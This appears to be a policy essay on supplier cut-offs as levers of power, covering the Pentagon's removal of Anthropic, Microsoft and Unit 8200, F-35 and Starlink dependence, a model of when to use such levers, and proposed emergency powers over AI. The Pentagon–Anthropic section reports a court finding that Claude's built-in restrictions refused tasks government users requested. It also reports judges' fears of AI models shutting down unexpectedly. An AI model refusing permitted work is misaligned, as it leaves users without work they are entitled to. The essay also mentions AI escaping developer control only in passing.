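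The State Department argues against building national alternatives. In *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, Helberg, its under secretary for economic affairs, describes forty governments each paying for its own cloud and model in a market too small to support one. By the time they have copied today's technology, he says, American companies will have moved on. He is arguing against the United Nations' plans for national AI systems and doesn't name Europe, but Reiners treats the argument as an answer to European ambitions too.

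Helberg has a good point about cost. Most countries could not afford to train a frontier model every year, and forty mediocre copies would waste a lot of money. His argument is much weaker against cheaper precautions, such as storing a tested open-weight model for emergencies while still using American ones, or sharing the cost of a common system with other countries. As Reiners notes, Helberg doesn't address why Europe wants independence.

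His main example also weakens his argument. He writes that the United States had no large maker of 5G equipment, so it bought from trusted allies and concentrated on software. It could do that safely because it did not expect those allies to cut it off. Europeans cannot say the same about Washington, which makes the American example harder for them to follow.

### Cut-offs with a name on them

Before June, the usual European example of an American kill switch was what happened at the International Criminal Court. The United States sanctioned the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, over its arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Khan then reportedly lost access to his Microsoft-hosted email. Microsoft told the British Parliament that the court had decided to disconnect him. Chavez writes that the company later corrected this testimony, after reports that it had warned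 the court to cut Khan off or lose its service. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court who has been under American sanctions since 2025, has also lost the use of American digital services.

These sanctions affected a handful of people, while Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people used the model it had to recall in June. Yet the French council discusses both in the same paragraph, as evidence of the same danger. Bystanders care less about how many people were affected than about whether they can imagine being next. Most companies will never issue a warrant for a head of government, so the sanctions on the court should worry them less than an order that applied to every foreigner. A European judge or official who might one day offend Washington could reasonably worry more about the sanctions.

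Companies also cut off customers by choice. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies more than half owned by Chinese firms, wherever those companies operated. Such a customer can't easily change its owners, so it has a strong reason to use Chinese models instead. A German-owned company could see that the rule did not apply to it. It could not get the same assurance from the June order, which did not depend on anything the company owned or did.

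The two cases also differ in who can reverse them. When a supplier refuses service, a customer can try to negotiate, and a government may be able to pressure the supplier, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic. In June, Anthropic had to turn away its foreign customers even though it wanted to keep serving them.

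## What do armed forces do when an AI or software supplier can refuse them?

An army that loses an AI model in the middle of an offensive may not be able to make up for it later, as a business usually can after a few weeks without one. Armed forces also have reason to expect a refusal when it would do the most harm, because a supplier is most likely to object to how they fight while they are at war.

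Suppose an army would lose 10 units from a refusal in peacetime and 1,000 in wartime, and that it is at war in 5 percent of years. If the chance of a refusal is 2 percent every year, in peace or war, the expected loss is about 1.2 units a year. If the supplier instead refuses only in wartime, in 40 percent of war years, the overall chance of a refusal is still 2 percent a year, but the expected loss is 20 units. The army should therefore be willing to pay about 17 times as much for a backup. It can often find the money because it doesn't have to make a profit and already buys ammunition it hopes never to use.

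### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Claude was the first AI model approved for the US military's classified networks, according to Air Force Times. Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI also had Pentagon contracts. But the military's classified work came to rely on Claude alone.

Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes a later court opinion, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave him three days to accept.

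On February 26, Amodei refused to drop Anthropic's limits on the use of Claude. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he argued that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. He also pointed out that the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine these into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The Pentagon had threatened to label Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to drop the limits. Amodei called these threats contradictory because one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential. He offered to help move the work to another supplier.

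The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth gave the company six months to hand over its work. Hegseth wrote that American forces would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech," according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). Within hours OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks. The United States went to war with Iran the day after that, and the military kept using Claude in the conflict.

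Hegseth formally applied the label on March 3. It bars the military and its contractors from using Claude in military systems, and Amodei said the government had never before applied it to an American company. On March 6 the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, by September 2. On May 1 it announced agreements with eight companies for classified work: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Oracle, SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI) and Reflection, a startup that had not publicly released a model.

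The Pentagon narrowly missed its deadline. On September 10 its technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). That included all the work on Maven, a Palantir system that analyzes intelligence. By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to a BBC report carried in Prensa Libre (*El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic had gone from being the sole supplier to having no role in about seven months, during a war.

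The Pentagon had issued the label under two different laws, and the courts disagreed. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin struck down one designation on August 27 as unlawful retaliation. She observed that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which did not fit a real fear of sabotage (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). In Washington, an appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one on September 25. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought in late November that it probably would.

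A court victory might restore Anthropic's reputation but not its contracts. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that even Lin's ruling left the military free to choose another supplier.

### Did the limits change what the military does?

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagree about how much the limits mattered in practice. Amodei wrote that, to Anthropic's knowledge, they had not slowed the military's adoption of Claude, and that the company had never objected to a particular operation. The Pentagon said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command," according to Fortune. Amodei countered that the limits covered broad areas of use, not operational decisions.

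The appeals court's opinion supports some of the Pentagon's account. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. The opinion also mentions a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an ongoing overseas operation. Both accounts could be accurate, because a model can refuse a request without anyone at the company deciding it should. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that this possibility worried the majority, which wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

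There is no public evidence that the military gave up a weapon or surveillance program because of Anthropic, or started one after leaving the company. OpenAI wrote in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that the Pentagon considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans to use OpenAI's models for it. If so, Anthropic's surveillance limit prohibited something the Pentagon wasn't planning to do, and its value lay in restraining a later government that might want to do it.

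Whether the new suppliers have looser limits is also uncertain. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" but claims its agreement has more guardrails than Anthropic's did. Its models run only in the cloud, with safeguards that OpenAI controls, and OpenAI can end the contract if the government breaks the terms. On March 2 OpenAI added a ban on deliberately monitoring Americans, including with purchased personal data, which was one of Amodei's main concerns. Scientific American attributes the addition to a backlash inside and outside OpenAI. This is the best evidence that Anthropic's refusal had some effect on the terms of military AI, even though Anthropic lost the work.

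OpenAI's contract sets a weaker limit on weapons than the one Anthropic wanted. It bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to those rules as they stand today, so a later change would not loosen it. The terms for the other seven companies are secret. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth in July to request all eight contracts and ask whether he had offered any company terms he had refused Anthropic. She also cited reports that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to give in.

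Some of this diversification would have happened without the dispute. Michael said that relying on one model was a mistake in any case, because the leading developer changes so often. By February 23, the day before Hegseth's ultimatum, the Pentagon had already agreed to use xAI's Grok in classified systems. The dispute better explains why the Pentagon removed Anthropic completely instead of keeping Claude as one of several models. Anthropic hadn't switched anything off, so the Pentagon was responding to what the company might refuse later.

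The Pentagon was slower to give up Anthropic where it had no good substitute. In June, three months after the label, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was reportedly using Claude Mythos for offensive cyber operations, with about half a dozen Anthropic engineers on site (Ferreira, 2026, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*). Parts of the agency lost access to Mythos 5 later that month, but only because the White House imposed limits, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*.

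Officials disagree about whether the switch left users with worse tools. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok much faster. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. But the official blamed missing features, such as the ability to build AI agents, so the comparison is little evidence of how good the replacement models are.

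Having several suppliers protects the Pentagon only if they don't all refuse the same thing. OpenAI says that several other leading developers generally share its red lines. If they all held to a limit, the military would have no other supplier to turn to, but each developer would know that the first to drop the limit could win the others' work.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Israel's military got around a supplier's refusal even faster. On August 6, 2025, the Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit, was storing huge numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft (2025) said that its standard terms forbid storing data from mass surveillance of civilians, and opened a formal review on August 15. On September 25 it disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. JNS describes this as the first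 known case of an American technology company withdrawing services from the Israeli military since the Gaza war began.

By then the unit had apparently taken its data elsewhere. The Guardian reported that the unit moved as much as 8,000 terabytes out of a Dutch data center within days of the August article, and that intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military confirmed this. No public evidence shows that the surveillance stopped, so the project may have continued without Microsoft.

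The seven weeks between the article and the cut-off gave the unit time to move. A faster cut-off might have hurt it more, but Microsoft opened its review only after journalists reported what the unit was doing. Microsoft also cut off only particular services and kept its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity. Human Rights Watch (2025) and other groups urged Microsoft to suspend any business that contributed to abuses.

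Israel had already taken precautions with other suppliers in 2021. Its cloud contract with Google and Amazon, called Nimbus, forbids them to cut off government users, even those who break the companies' standard terms, the Guardian reported in October 2025. Such a clause takes the decision away from the companies' managers and employees, but not from the US government.

### Allies that depend on Washington

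Armed forces also depend on other governments. Ukraine uses American intelligence to find targets and get warning of missile attacks. In early March 2025, after Trump and President Volodymyr Zelensky argued in public, the Trump administration stopped sharing that intelligence for about a week. The sharing resumed after Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, so the lever produced a quick concession. Russian troops were retaking the Kursk region at the time, but their offensive had begun earlier, and it is hard to say how much the pause helped them.

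The pause also made European governments worry about their F-35s, the American fighter jets that many of them fly. Some politicians feared that Washington could switch the jets off remotely. The Pentagon office that runs the F-35 program said there was no kill switch, and no public evidence contradicts it.

The jets do need continuing American support. They identify enemy radars using data files that most foreign air forces get from American laboratories. They also need software updates, and spare parts from a pool that the Pentagon manages. Without this support they would still fly at first, but they would miss newer threats and spend more and more time on the ground. This gradual decline would resemble that of Chinese chip factories that lost ASML's technicians. Israel is less exposed because it negotiated the right to add its own systems.

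Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, connects much of Ukraine's front line. Musk wrote in March 2025 that "their entire front line would collapse if I turned it off," though he promised never to do so. In July 2025, Reuters reported that he had ordered a shutdown over part of southern Ukraine during a 2022 counteroffensive. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

The table shows what European governments, and Canada's, had done about each of these dependencies by the end of 2025.

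| Dependence | Decisions after March 2025 | Already under way | Only under discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | German contract worth €1.7 billion for radar satellite images | French military satellites | An intelligence unit inside the European Commission |
| F-35 | Spain ruled the jet out; Britain chose 12 more and Denmark 16 more | Two projects for new fighters, one led by France and Germany, the other by Britain, Italy and Japan | Canada cutting its order; Portugal choosing another jet |
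| Starlink | €1.5 billion in new capital for its French rival Eutelsat, with France the largest investor | The EU's IRIS² satellites, under contract since December 2024; German-funded Eutelsat service in Ukraine | A separate network for the German military |

The intelligence pause probably made the German contract easier to justify, but Germany was also rearming against Russia and needed images to protect its new brigade in Lithuania. In January 2026 President Emmanuel Macron said that France was providing two-thirds of Ukraine's intelligence and that the United States had provided nearly all of it a year earlier, but he didn't explain how he measured this. Europe had no satellites to replace the American ones that detect missile launches.

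Denmark's decision to order more F-35s in October 2025 is the most surprising. Trump had threatened to take Greenland from it, and the chairman of its parliament's defense committee had publicly regretted choosing the jet. But Denmark already had the pilots, hangars and training for the F-35, and no European company sold a stealth fighter. The European replacements will not be ready until at least the mid-2030s.

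Ukraine also had little choice about using Starlink. In April 2025 it had roughly 50,000 Starlink terminals and fewer than 1,000 from Eutelsat, which had about a tenth as many satellites as Starlink. A new satellite network takes many years to build, as Europe found with Galileo.

### Why some customers leave and others only complain

A supplier with several close competitors loses its reach fastest. The Pentagon replaced Claude in months and Unit 8200 apparently moved its data in days, because other companies already sold something similar and wanted the business. The only maker of a complex system can keep most of its reach for years after losing its customers' trust. Denmark, for example, may have considerably raised its estimate of p in the rule pL > F, but F was the cost of developing a new fighter or managing without a stealth jet.

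These are only a few cases, and they differ in other ways. Software is easier to replace than aircraft even when it has few competitors, and the Pentagon had more money and authority than Ukraine did. The NSA's use of Mythos suggests that competition still matters within software, because the agency kept using an Anthropic model in the field where Anthropic was furthest ahead.

The slow loss of leverage can still be large. An air force keeps a fighter for about 30 years, so when Spain chose not to buy the F-35, that limited American leverage over its air force into the 2050s. A count of the F-35s now in service would not show this loss, because Spain never had any.

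## When is it worth using a lever that wears out?

The Pentagon needed about seven months to replace Claude, while Denmark will have no European substitute for the F-35 until at least the mid-2030s. How a controller treats a lever should probably depend on whether it will soon be useless anyway or could last for decades.

Hackers face a similar choice. A secret flaw in an enemy's software is useful until somebody repairs it, and attacking through it may alert the enemy. But the enemy may also find the flaw while the hacker waits. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, worked out when to use such a resource. They also applied their model to China's rare earths, and it fits other control levers reasonably well.

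### The price of using a lever

The model divides time into periods, such as years. At the start of each year the controller learns the current stakes, s, which is what it would gain by using the lever now. It doesn't know what the stakes will be in later years, only how likely each level is. The rule needs four more quantities:

- S is the chance that the lever will still work next year if the controller uses it now.
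- P is the chance that it will still work next year if the controller doesn't use it. (This is unrelated to the small p in pL > F.)
- w is the weight the controller puts on the future. If w is 0.9, a gain of 10 next year counts as 9 today.
- V is the value of starting a year with a working lever, before learning that year's stakes.

Decay without use is 1 − P, and erosion through use is P − S.

If the controller uses the lever, it gains s now and has a chance S of still having the lever next year, which is worth s + wSV in total. If it waits, it gets wPV. It should therefore use the lever when

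s ≥ w(P − S)V.

The right-hand side is the price of using the lever: the extra risk of losing it, multiplied by what it would be worth later.

V depends on how the controller plans to use the lever. Suppose it acts only when the stakes reach some threshold, which happens with probability q, and gains G on average when it does. Then V = q(G + wSV) + (1 − q)wPV, which gives

V = qG / [1 − wP + qw(P − S)].

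In one of Axelrod and Iliev's examples, a die roll sets the stakes each year, the discount factor w is 0.9, and using the resource halves its chance of surviving. If an unused resource has only a 10 percent chance of lasting another year, the owner does best to use it whatever the roll. If it is certain to last, the owner should wait for a 4 or higher. Waiting is even more attractive if the six possible gains are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, because the rare large gains are worth more.

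### Saving the lever for emergencies

Emergencies are rarer than a high roll of a die, and much more serious. Suppose that in 95 percent of years a controller would gain 1 by using its lever, and in the other 5 percent an emergency raises that gain to 100. Let w be 0.95 and S be 0.3, so a used lever has a 30 percent chance of working the next year.

If P is 0.95, a policy of using the lever only in emergencies is worth 5 / (0.0975 + 0.0309), or about 39. A policy of using it every year gains an average of 5.95 a year while the lever lasts, and is worth 5.95 / (1 − 0.285), or about 8.3. Using the lever on an ordinary matter would gain 1 but lose about 24 in expected future value.

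| P, the chance an unused lever lasts another year | Value if saved for emergencies | Value if used every year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 38.9 | 8.3 |
| 0.43 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| 0.35 | 7.5 | 8.3 |

When P is 0.35, the expected loss from using the lever is only about 0.4, so using it is worthwhile even for an ordinary matter. A controller that waits has only about a 1 in 13 chance of still having the lever when the first emergency comes, compared with about an even chance when P is 0.95.

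If a lever would last a long time unused, saving it for emergencies can be the better policy even when using it wears it down only slightly. With P at 0.95, the controller should save the lever if using it lowers the chance of survival to 0.90. Using it every year becomes the better policy when S is above about 0.93. The choice can therefore depend on a difference of two percentage points between P and S, which is too small to detect in the evidence on sanctions or chips.

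### Was China too early in 2010?

Axelrod and Iliev thought China used its rare earth lever prematurely against Japan in 2010. They rated P very high, because other countries had willingly closed their own mines and bought cheap Chinese supplies. They rated S very low, because the export halt was obvious and importers could protect themselves by investing in other sources. Such a lever is worth saving for very high stakes, and they doubted that the release of one boat captain qualified.

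They also wrote that China had lost the ability to coerce anyone in the same way again, but it used rare earths to win concessions from the United States twice in 2025, so S was evidently higher than they believed. Their advice to wait may still have been right, since waiting is the better choice in the example above even when S is 0.90. But they assumed that Beijing had ordered the halt, which is still disputed.

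### The case for using AI levers early

The best open-weight model is about three months behind the best closed ones, so the power to deny people a particular model's capabilities may last only months. Over several years, P for that lever is close to zero. A government that sees a worthwhile use for it has little reason to wait for a better one.

The same argument can apply to levers that last longer, if using them also slows down the target. Export controls on EUV machines may have kept Chinese engineers from learning how to run the machines. If so, the United States and its allies made the lever more likely to survive by using it, which means S was higher than P. In that case, the controller should use the lever even if it gains nothing else. Axelrod and Iliev don't consider this possibility, because a hacker's attack doesn't make the victim worse at finding flaws.

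Using a lever early may also achieve more than using it later. If AI is improving quickly and a lead in computing power helps a country build the next generation of models, delaying a rival by a year now could matter more than delaying it by a year after it has caught up. The Asia Society analysis defends chip controls on similar grounds.

Officials may also use a lever early for a worse reason. An official who expects to leave office next year may care little about the state of the lever in ten years, which amounts to a low w. That official can take credit for using the lever and leave it weakened for a successor.

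### The case for waiting

In the model, emergencies are as likely and as serious in the future as they are now. With AI, the worst ones may come later, because more capable systems could do more damage if criminals used them or if they escaped their developers' control. A government that wears out its levers responding to today's jailbreaks might need them much more later.

Growing stakes can make it better to save a short-lived lever than to use it constantly. Constant use was better with P at 0.35 and S at 0.3, but suppose the ordinary and emergency stakes both double every year at the same P and S. Each year's delay then doubles what the lever could gain, so 2w replaces w in the formulas. Saving the lever is now worth about 14.7, compared with 13.8 for using it every year. The stakes don't have to double forever for this to hold, because a lever this fragile seldom lasts more than a few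 years.

Waiting makes sense, roughly, if the stakes grow faster than the lever decays. If the stakes grow by 50 percent a year and the lever has a 60 percent chance of lasting the year, the expected gain from saving it for next year's emergency is 10 percent lower than from using it now (1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9). If the stakes double, the expected gain from waiting is 20 percent higher.

A government also shouldn't save a lever for an emergency that the lever couldn't stop. Cutting off a hosted model does nothing about copies that have already leaked, and refusing to sell chips does little in the first week of a crisis.

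Early use therefore makes the most sense for access to a particular model, and for equipment controls if they do hold back the alternatives. Waiting makes the most sense when a lever would last for years if left alone and using it would mainly speed up the search for substitutes. Controls on finished chips may be an example, though the evidence on how much they sped up Chinese chipmaking is poor.

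### What the model leaves out

An academic writing on a University of Kent blog in 2014 complained that Axelrod and Iliev ask their readers to guess probabilities and measure "unmeasurables." Paulson and Griffin's *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict* offered a rival model, partly because it has fewer hard-to-measure quantities. The objection is fair, but a controller doesn't always need precise numbers. In the main example, it only needs to know whether P is above or below 0.43.

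A more serious problem is that P is a fixed number, which ignores the target's ability to plan ahead. The target may work out which emergency the controller is waiting for. If the US government said it was saving its strictest chip controls for a war over Taiwan, China would have a strong reason to stockpile chips before starting one. P would then fall even though the US had not used the controls. Axelrod and Iliev acknowledge that a fuller treatment would let both sides respond to each other.

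The model also leaves out bystanders. A hacker who attacks one company can often keep the attack secret from the others, but every government in Europe saw the June order against Anthropic. An order about one AI model can also make foreigners distrust American chips and cloud services. A controller deciding whether to use a lever should therefore count the influence it would lose over everyone watching, including through everything else they buy from it. Counted this way, the June order seems to have given up more future influence than the short life of a single AI model would suggest.

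Finally, the resource in the model either works or doesn't, while most levers lose their reach gradually. The arithmetic still holds if the gain from using a lever is proportional to its reach. An S of 0.3 then means the lever keeps 30 percent of its reach after each use. But some emergencies need nearly complete control. If the aim is to keep a dangerous capability away from everyone, a lever that still covers 70 percent of suppliers may be almost useless.

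### Do people believe in a lever that nobody uses?

A controller might get what it wants by threatening a cut-off, without the damage of carrying it out. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, examined 195 cases in which the United States threatened or imposed sanctions over trade barriers, labor standards or environmental rules. In 69 percent of them, it never imposed the sanctions. The other country made significant concessions in two-thirds of those cases, compared with 42 percent of the cases in which sanctions took effect.

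| Dispute | Cases | Success when the US only threatened | Success when it imposed sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade barriers | 86 | 56% | 33% |
| Labor standards | 33 | 58% | 0% |
| Environmental rules | 76 | 92% | 53% |

These figures don't show that a threat works better than sanctions on the same country. A country that would rather give in than suffer sanctions will usually do so as soon as it believes the threat, so sanctions are imposed mostly on stubborn countries. Drezner chose economic and regulatory disputes because their formal procedures put threats on record. Threats over military matters are often secret and may succeed less often.

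In Drezner's cases, the government making the threats imposed sanctions nearly a third of the time. If it never had, other countries might have stopped taking its threats seriously. Morgan and Miers set out this logic in a 1999 model, in which the controller can't tell weak targets, which would give in under sanctions, from tough ones, which would hold out. If the controller never carried out its threats, weak targets would pretend to be tough, so it must sometimes impose sanctions to discourage them from pretending.

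Peterson's *Sending a Message* uses American threats from 1971 to 2000 to test whether countries learn from how the United States treated others. He found strong evidence that a country was less likely to give in if the United States had recently backed down from a threat against another country. He found weaker evidence that a country was more likely to give in if the United States had recently imposed sanctions.

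A controller that has never threatened to use a lever has no record of backing down, so Peterson's result is a better argument against careless threats than against leaving a lever unused. Threats can also themselves weaken a lever, as European and Chinese preparations for expected cut-offs show. A controller that wants to keep a lever for emergencies should therefore threaten to use it rarely, and only when prepared to follow through.

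It is also unclear whether the two sides' assessments of each other explain why threats work. The 1999 model predicts, for example, that threats succeed more often when the sanctions would cost the threatening country little, or when that country cares more about the issue. In *Talking to the Hand*, Morgan and Kobayashi (2021) tested some of the model's predictions, including these, against a large dataset of sanctions and found no support for them. Morgan, who had helped write the model, and Kobayashi suggested that researchers study how governments enforce the law and how companies adjust to it.

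That suggestion fits AI levers well. Anthropic turned off its models in June because the order was legally binding, and it didn't need to see the government give another developer such an order first. A lever that works through companies in the controller's own country may stay believable for a long time without use if the legal power is clear and the companies can comply.

### Why a threat needs a promise

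A threat gives people a reason to obey only if they expect obedience to keep them safe. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), tested how power and past restraint affect that expectation. They gave 1,028 Americans a story set in 2025, in which China demands that the United States recognize its claim to the islands it disputes with Japan. The researchers randomly varied which country was stronger in the region and whether China had kept to an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam or pressed Vietnam for more.

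People who read that China was stronger found its threat more believable, but they had less faith in its assurance that it would leave the United States alone if the United States gave in. Learning that China had kept its deal with Vietnam made the assurance more believable and had no detectable effect on how believable the threat was. It also made people about 13 percent less willing to resist the demand.

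This result is encouraging for a controller that wants to seem both dangerous and safe to deal with. However, the participants were members of the public reacting to an invented crisis, and officials might think differently. Restraint in the experiment also meant keeping to a deal rather than leaving a lever unused, so the result doesn't show that people would believe a threat from a country that had never acted on one.

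Pauly (2024), in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, studied the same problem, which he calls the assurance dilemma, through the nuclear negotiations with Iran. In *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to a later book, the dilemma is that whatever a government does to make its threats more believable tends to make its promises of restraint less believable. In the 1990s, for example, Saddam Hussein came to think that no amount of cooperation with weapons inspectors would end the sanctions on Iraq. He told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors," and he chose to defy the inspectors.

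*The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the book's conclusion, applies the idea to a supply lever. In 1941 the United States provided about 80 percent of Japan's oil. President Roosevelt restricted the supply and deliberately kept Japan unsure of his policy. When Japanese negotiators offered concessions in August and September, he added conditions, and in November he added ten more demands. Japan's leaders concluded that nothing they could accept would bring the oil back, and they went to war. Pauly grants that no theory of coercion can fully explain that decision, but the case shows that a target with no hope of regaining access may do something much worse than build a substitute.

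An assurance can work without being perfect. Libya gave up its nuclear program in 2003 after months of American and British reassurance, and eight years later American and British aircraft helped overthrow its leader. Iran still agreed to limit its own program in 2015. According to Pauly, it helped that the Obama administration had separated the nuclear sanctions from those over missiles and foreign policy, so Iran could see which ones a nuclear deal would lift. The June order didn't offer foreign users of Anthropic's models a bargain like this.

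### What sudden denial teaches

Restrictions on individual users can also backfire when those users have no interest in politics. On September 29, 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram on the mainland. People could still reach it through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. Few people in China used one at the time.

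Researchers who studied the block collected 419,279 Instagram posts tagged with locations in mainland China. The block drove away nearly half of the people in their sample who posted on an average day, reducing the number from 6,368 to 3,376. The rest found a way around it. VPN Express, the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in China the day before, rose to sixth. The researchers roughly estimate that between 8 and 16 million people kept using Instagram by evading the block.

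A VPN that lets people reach Instagram also lets them reach everything else the government has blocked. New Twitter accounts in China rose by more than 600 percent on the day the government blocked Instagram, although it had blocked Twitter since 2009. Most of the new users had come for celebrities and sports, but within days some began to follow political accounts and discuss the protests. The protests don't explain the surge, because they had begun three days earlier and there was no similar jump in Hong Kong, where Instagram still worked.

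The government had therefore weakened its control over Twitter by using its control over Instagram. A model of a single lever misses this kind of damage. The government regained some control over the next few months by making VPNs harder to use, though the researchers couldn't tell whether it did so because of the surge. But some of the effect lasted. When the dissident Liu Xiaobo died in 2017, the people discussing him on Twitter included about three times as many users who had joined in the week after the Instagram block as the researchers would have expected from normal sign-ups.

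The researchers expect this effect when a block is sudden, people have no good substitute for what they lost, and evasion carries little risk of punishment. AI services could meet all three conditions. The June order was a poor test, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. If a government suddenly cut people off from every leading American model after years of daily use, many would learn to run an open-weight model on their own machines. They would still know how at the next cut-off, whichever company or model it affected.

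A government that withdraws a service slowly can sometimes avoid teaching people how to evade the block. China slowed Google down for years before blocking it completely in 2014, which may have given users time to switch to Chinese alternatives. Emergencies are what a controller most wants to save its lever for, but they leave no time for a slow withdrawal, so emergency use is the kind most likely to teach people how to escape the lever.

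## How could emergency powers over AI be kept for rare use?

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI that expressly rejected mandatory licensing or advance approval of new models, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*. Ten days later, his Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two models already on sale. A government can plan to hold emergency powers over AI in reserve and still use them when something alarms it, so keeping their use rare requires restraints that hold even then.

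### What governments can do now, and what Congress is considering

The US Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a license, for national security or foreign policy reasons, before technology goes abroad or to a foreigner inside the United States. The act sets no time limit on the requirement and exempts the department from most of the usual law on challenging federal agencies in court.

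The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model where "necessary and appropriate." Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that refuse. The fine can be up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power has no fixed end date. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the British government introduced in November 2025, would let ministers give national security directions to operators of large data centers, though the bill is about essential services rather than AI models.

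The US Congress is considering several new powers over AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most serious bills, called FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI. All three would create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. A narrower bill would give the Department of Homeland Security a shutdown power (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Anthropic has also circulated its own draft bill, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

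| Proposal | Who decides | When | What they could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Before the release of any advanced model | Refuse approval |
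| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Secretary of Commerce | Serious and immediate danger, or an unacceptable risk before release | Halt a model or block its release |
| "Kill switch" bill | Department of Homeland Security | Certain emergencies, including loss of control | Shut down or limit a model |
| Anthropic's draft | A judge in Washington | Imminent threat of death or severe injury to over 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage | Prohibit a model's release or use |

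None of these is law. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, together introduced the July version of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), which sets out its emergency power in unusual detail. The secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, then a final order lasting 90 days, and could renew the final order. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

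### Do emergency powers stay rare?

The use of emergency powers can grow over time, as it has under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The act lets the president block foreign transactions after declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary" threat from abroad. Jimmy Carter first used it in 1979, during the Iranian hostage crisis. The Congressional Research Service counted 69 emergencies declared under the act by January 2024, of which 39 were still in force, including Carter's.

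Emergencies last this long because a president can renew one every year by issuing a short notice, while Congress can end it only by passing a resolution that the president can veto. Even export controls depended on IEEPA for 17 years after the ordinary law behind them lapsed in 2001. Presidents kept renewing an emergency until Congress passed the 2018 act.

IEEPA is one of many emergency laws. Healy's *Restoring Congressional Oversight over Emergency Powers* cites a count of more than 130 powers that a president can invoke by declaring an emergency, most of which need little more than a signature. Presidents long used most of the powers outside IEEPA sparingly. Goitein's *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (2025) describes a tradition of self-restraint in which presidents declared emergencies outside IEEPA after sudden events like the September 11 attacks and Hurricane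 Katrina. Trump ended that tradition in 2019 by declaring an emergency to pay for a border wall after Congress had refused him the money. He said, "I didn't need to do this. But I'd rather do it much faster." In August 2026 he declared another emergency, over the power grid (KTRH, *President Trump Declares National Emergency To Protect U.S. Power Grid*, 2026).

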